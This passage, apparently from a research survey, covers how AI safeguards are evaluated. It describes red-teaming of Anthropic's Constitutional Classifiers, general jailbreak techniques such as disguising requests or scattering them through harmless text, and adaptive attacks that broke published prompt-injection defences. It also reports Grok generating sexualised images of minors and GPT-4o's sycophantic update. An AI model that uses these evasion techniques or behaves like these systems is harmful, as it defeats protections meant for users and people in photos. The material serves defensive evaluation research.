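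An LLM graded each answer against a list of points taken from answers by a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from that model. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

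The prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have sold it. The grading was easier to beat than the classifiers. The most successful participants mostly reworded the questions to look harmless or produced very long answers that scored points through their length.

Using a sample of the participants' prompts, Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed:

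| Set-up | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these prompts, nearly all the protection came from outside the model. The figure in the first row is probably low because participants tended to change the meaning of the questions to avoid the classifiers, which made even an unguarded model's answers less useful.

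The second version used classifiers that needed less computation, had a much longer list of permitted topics, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They increased the computation required by 23.7%. The refusal rate rose by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 customer conversations, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

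Attacks on the model with safety training but no classifiers thus succeeded 14% of the time in one test and 86% in the other. The tests used different releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the prompts probably account for most of the gap. For the second test, Sharma and colleagues had discarded every prompt that failed against a model without safety training. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the first version and the low refusal rate belongs to the second, so combining the two results would be a mistake.

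A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test. For a week, anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, which is longer than many jailbreaks take to find, but four entrants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

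### The 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or disguise the answer so that it looked harmless without the request. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. A test that records only whether an answer got through would therefore overstate what the attacker gained.

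Anthropic's first remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It worked better than the old pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. The next version therefore used a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything.

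The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. This costs almost nothing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

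The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. It also makes the boundary between model and safeguard less clear. An ordinary filter can protect any model, but this probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity and would have to be retrained for another model.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Compute is reported relative to the older pair of classifiers.

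| Design | Guarded model | Computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in customer traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

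The cost saving is large and convincing. The improvement in security from the first row to the last is less certain because the counts are small. If the final design were as easy to break as the oldest one, and attempts were independent, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The guarded models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payment scheme between tests.

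No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. No one in the programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is a good reason not to conclude that the final design has no universal jailbreaks.

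### What an outsider could repeat

Researchers outside Anthropic can reproduce almost none of these figures. The classifiers, their training data and their exact thresholds are private, and Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to keep the system secure. Measuring refusal rates in customer traffic requires access to customers' conversations, and the cost figures depend on how Anthropic runs its servers.

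The method is easier to reuse. Sharma and colleagues published an example constitution and their grading procedure, and Cunningham and colleagues give the formulas for training the probe. They set the thresholds for their comparisons so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that other researchers use. An independent team could build similar classifiers around an open model, much as McKenzie and colleagues did with their layered system, and apply the same standard. If the classifiers worked, this would confirm the general idea, but it wouldn't check any of Anthropic's numbers.

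The public challenge was a partial exception. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during that week, so if a participant shared a successful attack, someone else could try it on the same defence until the challenge ended.

### Effort, breadth and time to repair

An attack success rate on a fixed list of prompts soon loses its value for a live system because the provider can block those prompts. The rate then falls even if a slightly different attack still works as well as before. Live testing can measure other things.

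*Effort to first success* is the time, money or number of attempts that people need to find a working attack. Testers can measure it again after each repair, since attackers can look for a new attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so recording only whether an attack eventually succeeded would have hidden this difference.

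Hours of effort are comparable only when the attackers have similar skills and tools. Thirty hours of work by an expert with automated tools is not equivalent to thirty hours by a newcomer, and a larger prize may attract better people. Attackers also need comparable feedback. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. On the other hand, the earlier bounty paid in full for answers with half the detail, so participants had no reason to look for a stronger attack.

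*Breadth* is the share of target questions that one method can get the model to answer. Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that works on only some of the questions also exposes a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial successes, in proportion to the number of questions answered, but it cared most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten of them would be about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent or equally difficult, and an attacker may already know some of them, so Willison's objection still matters where a single answer could do serious harm.

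*Time to repair* is how long an attack keeps working after it is discovered. It is the most natural measure for a system under constant maintenance, but Anthropic's public challenge couldn't provide it because the classifiers stayed the same throughout. A provider could measure it by recording when each report arrived, when the fix went live, and whether small variations of the attack still worked afterwards.

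The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a broader procedure that includes such evidence. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. It then lists the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous users out, and some, such as procedures for fixing new weaknesses, maintain the others. Tests of a bare model can't cover the last two kinds. Next, the developer collects evidence, with outside organisations running some of the tests or reviewing the results, and sets a schedule for retesting. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the schedule are good enough and explains why, preferably to outside reviewers and in a redacted public version.

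The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past each safeguard and combine the estimates. They then use an "uplift model" to estimate how much real-world misuse the safeguards would prevent, based on the combined estimate and tests of the AI model's dangerous abilities. After release, a continuing bounty programme or regular testing shows whether the estimate still holds. If the risk becomes too high, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts the product.

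Results from separate tests of each defence are hard to combine. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Testing the complete system, at least on a sample, would show which figure is closer to the actual rate.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Human testing and repeated attempts are expensive, so many researchers have relied on lists of old attacks instead. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much confidence such tests deserve in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had attack success rates reported as near zero. For each defence, they chose an attack they expected to work and adapted it. They used three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 participants.

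| Type of defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Adds, marks or repeats instructions | Above 95% for all three defences |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Secret knowledge | Checks for a signal that the attacker shouldn't know | 95% for one; the other failed in every case tested |

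Fixed attacks had been much less successful. Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, and one of the training defences 2%. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues didn't test them all in the same way. They also assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences. Three of the four filters were small detectors of an older type, and the attack software had access to each filter's confidence scores, which a commercial provider might not reveal. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters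 useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results cast doubt on any claim of robustness that rests on fixed prompts, whether the model tested is open or closed.

### The dispute over secrecy

An adaptive attack depends on knowledge of the defence. Rando and colleagues accept that the layered systems companies now use have protected users from harmful content, but they object that complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous, reproducible and adaptive evaluation. They add that attempts to keep researchers from analysing other kinds of systems have led to serious security breaches. Newer models may well resist more attacks on average, but Rando and colleagues see little improvement in the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable.

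The reply is that a real attacker faces the same difficulty and is also monitored by the provider. Anthropic argues that outside a public challenge it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. For several categories, including biology, it also charges for requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything, and says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks. An attack that needs thousands of attempts therefore costs money and attracts attention. A test on a private copy of an open model would not measure either effect.

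Nasr and colleagues provide some evidence that keeping a defence's design secret helps, but doesn't stop most attacks. MELON, one of the secret-knowledge defences, runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the results. Their automated attack beat it 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% with full details. Google's Model Armor, the only proprietary filter in the study, also failed more than 90% of the time, though the attack software received the filter's confidence scores. This is a small sample, and Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this study and the paper by Rando and colleagues.

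The case for monitoring and rapid repair is therefore stronger than the case for secrecy. A provider can watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses even if attackers know the general design, so it can tell testers more than it tells the public. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. Anthropic partly did this when it described the prototype's architecture to the participants in its bounty programme, and the prototype still withstood their attacks.

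## The case for making closed systems identifiable

A provider can explain its defences to testers in detail and replace those defences a week later. Ristea and Mavroudis regard such changes as normal maintenance and don't ask providers to stop making them. They want anyone who later examines a claim to be able to establish which configuration it was about.

Ordinary software is already identifiable by version. When someone finds a security hole in a program, a public record called a CVE entry lists the affected versions, so a company can check whether it runs one of them. The record makes it clear what the warning refers to, even though it doesn't make the program any safer.

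### Names, configurations and contexts

Ristea and Mavroudis call the step from a name to a configuration a *resolution*, and write it as a function:

$$r:\mathcal{I}\to\mathcal{S}\cup\{\bot\}$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of names, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of configurations, and $\bot$ means that the name leads nowhere, for example because the provider has retired the model. With a hosted service, the outcome can also depend on the circumstances $c$ of the request, such as the date, the country or the type of account. A name $i$ has *referential stability* over a context $C$, meaning a range of such circumstances, if it always leads to the same configuration $s$:

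$$r(i;c)=s\quad\text{for every }c\in C$$

Stability is therefore a property of the triple $(r,i,C)$ and not of the name alone. Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, illustrates how stability can vary. Git computes a *commit hash* from the content of a saved version, so different content gets a different hash, and the hash identifies the same version for every user in every year. A *branch* is a name that moves to the newest version whenever someone adds one. A *tag* marks a fixed point such as a release, but only by convention, because people can move or delete it.

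A model alias such as "gpt-4o" behaves like a Git branch, and a dated snapshot is at best like a tag. The alias is worse than a branch because after a branch is updated, its older versions normally stay in the repository, and a programmer who recorded the commit hash can fetch the right one. A researcher who used an alias has no hash to record and no way to fetch the old system.

A team that reports a 10% attack success rate for a chatbot asserts that some configuration let through 10% of the attacks, and that the chatbot's name refers to that configuration for everyone who will rely on the result. If the provider later replaces a filter, the second assertion fails for any context that extends beyond the change. Ristea and Mavroudis then call the claim *unbound*, even if the team measured the 10% perfectly. A claim is *bound* if the name is stable over the context and leads to a configuration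 that still exists. The requirement that the configuration still exists excludes retired models. A retired model's name is stable by definition, because it leads everyone to the same result (nothing), but nobody can use it to check a claim.

The team could bind its claim by limiting it to one account on one afternoon, but such a narrow claim is of little use to anyone else. It is also hard to decide what counts as a change. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. A new type of GPU probably doesn't matter when testing whether a filter blocks a whole category of requests, but it could matter for an attack that only just succeeds. Someone has to decide this for each claim, and OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, which changed repeatedly even under dated names, doesn't show which changes were material.

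### Uses of a stable reference

The most obvious use of a stable reference is in repeating a study, because it rules out a change in the system as the reason for a different result. Ristea and Mavroudis think this matters most in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and mental health, where independent replication is a central safeguard.

Making systems identifiable would also help people compare hosts. A test on one host helps the customers of another only if both run the same system, and a host may have removed safeguards or added its own without changing the model's name. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Google's Vertex AI applies its own detector for suspected child sexual abuse material to images sent to Anthropic's models, separately from Anthropic's filtering. Someone who tests a Claude model through Vertex may therefore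 be measuring Google's detector as well.

Stable references also let a regulator tell whether an audit is still valid. If an auditor certifies before release that a system meets a safety standard, the certificate holds only while the public is using that same system. Once the system changes, it needs a new audit. A regulator who can't tell whether it has changed must either order audits on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system.

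### The Grok image incident

In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), users of Musk's social network X could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and it undressed children and put them in sexualised positions.

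The company responded with restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it had limited image generation to paying subscribers. Five days later, X announced that it had blocked all users of the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X also stopped users from generating such pictures from scratch, but only in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Under the definition, $r(\text{Grok};c)$ now depended on the date, the user's country and the type of account, so an auditor with a paid account in one country couldn't assume that the findings applied to other users.

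Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which model version produced the images and which the company deployed as a remedy, and they conclude that the audit trail was "effectively broken". This is a fair description of what outsiders could see, but regulators may be able to reconstruct more. In January the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. If those records include deployment logs, they may show which configuration ran on which day, though no one could run it again from the logs alone.

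The search for a "model version" may also be too narrow. A company can add a payment requirement, a block on certain edits or a block by country without changing the weights. An auditor who could identify only the weights, even with certainty, might have concluded that nothing had changed.

Regulators also had to settle which services they were investigating. The European Commission opened a formal case on 26 January, partly to determine whether X sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X's three annual risk reports don't mention Grok as a risk. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants, and argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. She treated the Commission's case as unresolved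 in December 2026.

By October, the British media regulator Ofcom (2026) had used its formal powers to gather a large amount of evidence but still had not decided whether X had broken the law. That month, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* described new limits on the standalone Grok service for users in Britain and mentioned that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images of people. It gave no date for the Reuters test, so readers couldn't tell whether the test came before or after the limits.

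### What providers could supply

Providers could make their systems identifiable in several ways, which differ in what they establish and in how much outsiders have to trust the provider.

| Measure | What it would establish | Main cost | Whom outsiders must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated snapshot of the whole system | Which weights, prompts and filters a name is supposed to cover | Running old filters alongside new ones | The provider, to change nothing behind the name |
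| Change log | When an earlier result may have stopped applying | Staff time; possible hints to attackers about recent repairs | The provider, to list every change |
| Guaranteed retention period | How long others have to repeat a test | Storage and computing capacity for systems that few people use | The provider, to keep its promise |
| Archived access | Whether the old system still gives the published result | As above, plus vetting and secure access | The provider, to restore the right copy |
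| Signed attestation | That a particular configuration produced a reply | Special hardware, engineering and management of keys | The hardware maker, and the provider to set it up honestly |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model, or settings within stated limits, produced a reply | A great deal of extra computation | Whoever recorded which model the proof refers to |

Existing dated snapshots fall short of the first row because the date identifies only the model, and the filters and system prompt can change separately. A label for research on defences would need a part for each component, such as weights A, system prompt 12 and input filter 7. The provider could publish such labels without revealing the filter's design. Michaelov and colleagues ask authors to report at least the approximate version and the date of each test, because this can show readers when they should definitely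 *not* expect the same behaviour. Even a bare change log would help, because readers could look up what had changed since that date.

Retention is currently the weakest point. Ansari notes that OpenAI emails customers and updates a public page before it retires a model. Researchers therefore have a deadline for repeating a test, but they cannot repeat it after the model is retired.

Everything in the first four rows depends on the provider's honesty and competence. Attestation reduces this dependence. The provider runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, and at the start commits to a fingerprint of the weights and serving configuration. The hardware issues a signed report that ties this fingerprint to a cryptographic key, and the environment signs each reply with the key. A researcher who repeats a study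 can then check the signature and compare the report with the one from the original test, without seeing the weights. If the provider has changed anything the fingerprint covers, the reports differ.

The guarantee covers only the parts that the provider includes. If the filters run on another server, the reports will match even if every filter is new. *AEX* (2026), which proposes a method of signing exchanges with LLM services, notes that hardware attestation shows what code and environment are running, but connects them only indirectly to a particular exchange unless the application adds the link. Ristea and Mavroudis add that link by having the environment sign the replies. They still assume that the provider set everything up correctly, and their scheme does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

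A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation. For example, the provider could prove that a model with a certain hash produced an answer. Outsiders would then rely on mathematics instead of the hardware that attestation depends on. They would still need to know that the hash belongs to the model in the original study.

Ansari rates how close each technique is to practical use, based on the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He estimates that attestation is roughly two to three years away. Suitable hardware is already on the market, but none of the four companies offers attestation to customers through its API. He puts zero-knowledge proofs roughly five to ten years away, because generating them for the largest models takes too much computation. None of the companies offers test results that outsiders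 can verify cryptographically. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty techniques in the survey and gave five of them exactly the same rating.

With either technique, a mismatch shows that the comparison is invalid, but repeating the original test still requires an archived copy of the old system. Ristea and Mavroudis would reserve attestation for audits and comparisons between hosts, where a provider may have a reason to hide a change. They think regular probing from outside is good enough for ordinary research.

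### Who gets access

Researchers also need permission to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that providers' terms of service discourage independent safety research, because a provider can suspend or sue someone who tries to break its safeguards. It proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research and protect the researchers from losing their accounts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. Access to weights and internal activity allows stronger attacks, and access to documentation and training details helps auditors decide what to test.

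These proposals address different failures. A safe harbour lets more people test, but doesn't help them identify the system they tested. Deeper access can let auditors identify it, but other researchers still have to trust the auditors' account.

Companies have done more to admit selected auditors than to protect researchers in general. Ansari describes how Anthropic's usage policy lets it slow down, suspend or terminate a customer's access, and a researcher who sends hundreds of jailbreak prompts can look much like an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could record the configuration behind every test and repeat the test after each change. Whether this helps anyone else depends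 on what they are allowed to publish. These pledges also give no rights to a university group that wants to check the evaluators' work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers something closer to a safe harbour, though only for some researchers. The code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and has a chapter for developers of models that pose systemic risks. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models on the market, and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service. The company selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes. It doesn't have to do any of this for a model that counts as similarly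 safe to another, or safer. The access provisions cover versions on the market and don't mention retired ones, so they are better suited to finding new problems than to checking old results.

### Whether the law covers filters and prompts

Many AI rules start from the model. Ansari points out that the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and that this threshold does not depend on how anyone runs the model afterwards. But the threshold only determines which developers have duties, and some of those duties cover the deployed system. Under the code of practice, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and promise to keep it up to date. The report describes the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ, and under the code these safeguards include input and output filters.

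The report must also include the system prompt. GovAI, a research organisation, interprets this broadly in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Its criteria include whether the developer has supplied the prompt for every one of its systems using the model, and whether there is reason to suspect that a prompt is not really in use, for instance because it differs greatly from one that outsiders have extracted. The second check is sensible, and it shows how little the AI Office can verify from a document alone.

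Ristea and Mavroudis say that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires providers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system, but they don't discuss whether a new filter or a reworded system prompt would count. The Digital Services Act, the basis of the Grok case, applies to the functions of a very large online platform, so it can cover safeguards outside the weights. But it requires a risk assessment, which doesn't have to identify the configuration an evaluator tested.

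Providers may therefore have to report changes to filters and prompts, especially if they signed the European code. But none of these rules clearly requires a provider to tell the public, or researchers who have already published results, that it has replaced a filter.

### The objection that frozen systems stay vulnerable

A provider that learns of a working jailbreak has to repair its system quickly. If stable references required the provider to keep the old system in place until every study was finished, the public would be left at risk to protect researchers' results, and attackers would know exactly how long a published attack would work.

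A provider can keep a label tied to one configuration without leaving that configuration in public use. It can repair the public system at once, give the new configuration a new label, and keep a copy of the old one for vetted researchers. Software testers do much the same when they install a vulnerable version of a program on an isolated machine to study a known flaw. Ordinary users would have no access to the archived copy, so an attack that worked only on that copy would not threaten them.

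The copy would still need strong protection. A capable model with known holes in its safeguards is worth stealing, and each additional person with access increases the risk. The provider would also have an interest in choosing friendly researchers, which is a reason to let an outside body vet them. Some parts of a system can't be archived. If the original product searched the live web, a replication would need stored search results, and these wouldn't cover a new attack that led the model to search for something else.

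## How much closed systems change under one name

Archived copies, attestation and change logs all cost money. Whether they are worth paying for depends on how often providers change their systems and how much difference the changes make. Most of the known changes became public because something visibly went wrong and the company explained it. A few research groups have also tracked hosted systems over weeks or months, and their results are less worrying for some kinds of study than for others.

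### What providers change

The simplest change is to point an alias at another snapshot. Ristea and Mavroudis report, citing OpenAI's documentation, that "gpt-4o" pointed to the August 2024 snapshot when they tested it in spring 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, before that snapshot existed, so it must have moved the alias at least once. Someone who tested "gpt-4o" in the first weeks after launch and again in 2026 tested two different versions.

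A provider can also retrain a model's weights without changing its name. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI later blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning. This claim may be too strong, since those evaluations could have applied again after the reversal, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had restored exactly the same system.

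The system prompt can change while the weights stay the same. According to Chauvin and colleagues, this happened three times in 2025 to the version of Grok on X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. In the May incident, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The altered prompts went to users of X, so a researcher who tested Grok through xAI's API might not have noticed the changes.

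Some changes are accidental. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse for some users. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic reported that once a user had reached the wrong kind of server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Two careful testers could therefore have got different results on the same day, and each could have repeated their own result.

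Repairs after a published attack are harder to document because providers have little reason to announce them. The usual example is the commercial models that became resistant to a well-known 2023 attack. X's restrictions on Grok's image editing in January 2026 are better documented, and Anthropic has since retuned the classifiers around Claude Fable 5. Such repairs are a particular problem for research on attacks, because publishing a result can lead the provider to make a change that stops others from reproducing it.

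Finally, a provider can withdraw a model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Others could still inspect their data and code, but nobody could regenerate the data.

### The prime-number dispute

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known study of such changes. Before ChatGPT, the three had tested commercial machine-learning services and found significant shifts in a third of them. Their 2023 study compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from that year. It measured how much could change in three months under the name "GPT-4", but it didn't catch OpenAI making a secret change, since, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, these were openly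 different versions.

One test prompted the models to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. In the first release of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the GPT-4 figures as proof that the model had lost an ability.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that all 500 numbers were prime. Suppose a model ignores the number and says "prime" with probability $p$. If a share $\pi$ of the test numbers are prime, its expected accuracy is

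$$A=\pi p+(1-\pi)(1-p)$$

When every number is prime, $\pi=1$ and $A=p$, so the test measures only how often the model answers "prime". When half the numbers are prime, $A$ is 50% for any $p$. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On their reading, both versions were bad at the task and only the default guess had changed.

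Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test software tried to run along with the program. They concluded that people had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the prime test with composite numbers included. GPT-4 then scored 84% in March and 51% in June. A model would get the June score by always giving the same answer, but the March score is much too high for guesswork, so the reply doesn't explain the whole difference. The revised paper attributes part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to work step by step when told to, which is also a change in behaviour, but one that makes its answers less accurate.

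The distinction between ability and behaviour is less helpful when testing a defence, because a refusal is behaviour. The same study tested AIM, a role-play jailbreak popular at the time, on a set of sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate barely changed, from 100% to 96%. If one team had tested a filter on GPT-4 in March and another had tested a useless one in June, the useless filter could have appeared to stop most of the attacks.

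### Fingerprints behind six OpenAI names

OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` code should have made such changes easier to notice. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100 from one account in the United States, always with the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Only the time varied on their side, so any variation in the codes must have come from OpenAI.

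| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

A date in the model name made little difference. The dated version of GPT-4.1 had more fingerprints than the undated "gpt-4o", and even the name with the fewest had 37 in two months.

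A new fingerprint shows a different serving configuration, but the model's behaviour may not have changed. OpenAI could have moved a request to another group of machines, or installed new server software, without affecting the text in any way a user would notice. Ristea and Mavroudis compared the fingerprints but didn't report whether the answers changed with them. The figures therefore show that the exact configuration behind a name is unstable, but give almost no evidence about whether an attack success rate measured in March would still hold in May.

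The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of the snapshot's total. "gpt-4.1" shared 156 with its own dated version, or 96%. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared none with each other or with any other name. This suggests that a fingerprint depends partly on the snapshot and partly on something that changes much more often. A researcher could probably have used the overlaps to tell when OpenAI pointed an alias to a different snapshot, but not whether a snapshot was still the same in every respect that matters.

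### Live monitoring of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in the output itself by querying 189 *endpoints* every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider, so the same model on two hosts counts twice. They compared each day's token probabilities with the next day's, and flagged a change only when the difference was large both in absolute terms and relative to what was normal for that endpoint. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

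Some endpoints entered the study late or disappeared early, so each provider's number of changes has to be compared with the total time Chauvin and colleagues watched its endpoints. For example, ten endpoints watched for six months each give five years of observation in total.

| Provider | Changes per year | Changes | Years of observation | Endpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
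| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

The overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year is a poor estimate for closed models, because 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues don't give the number of open-weight endpoints, but 152 of the 189 endpoints belonged to seven providers that offer open-weight models. Those 152 had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 a year. The other 37, at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 a year.

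This should worry anyone who rents an open-weight model from a host, and Chauvin and colleagues think users of open models are especially likely to expect stability. On Crusoe, a version of DeepSeek-R1 began to favour a different first token from one day to the next. On Fireworks, a dated DeepSeek model changed three times in about six months. But at least one of the 37 changes looks trivial. On Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone had adjusted the tokenizer.

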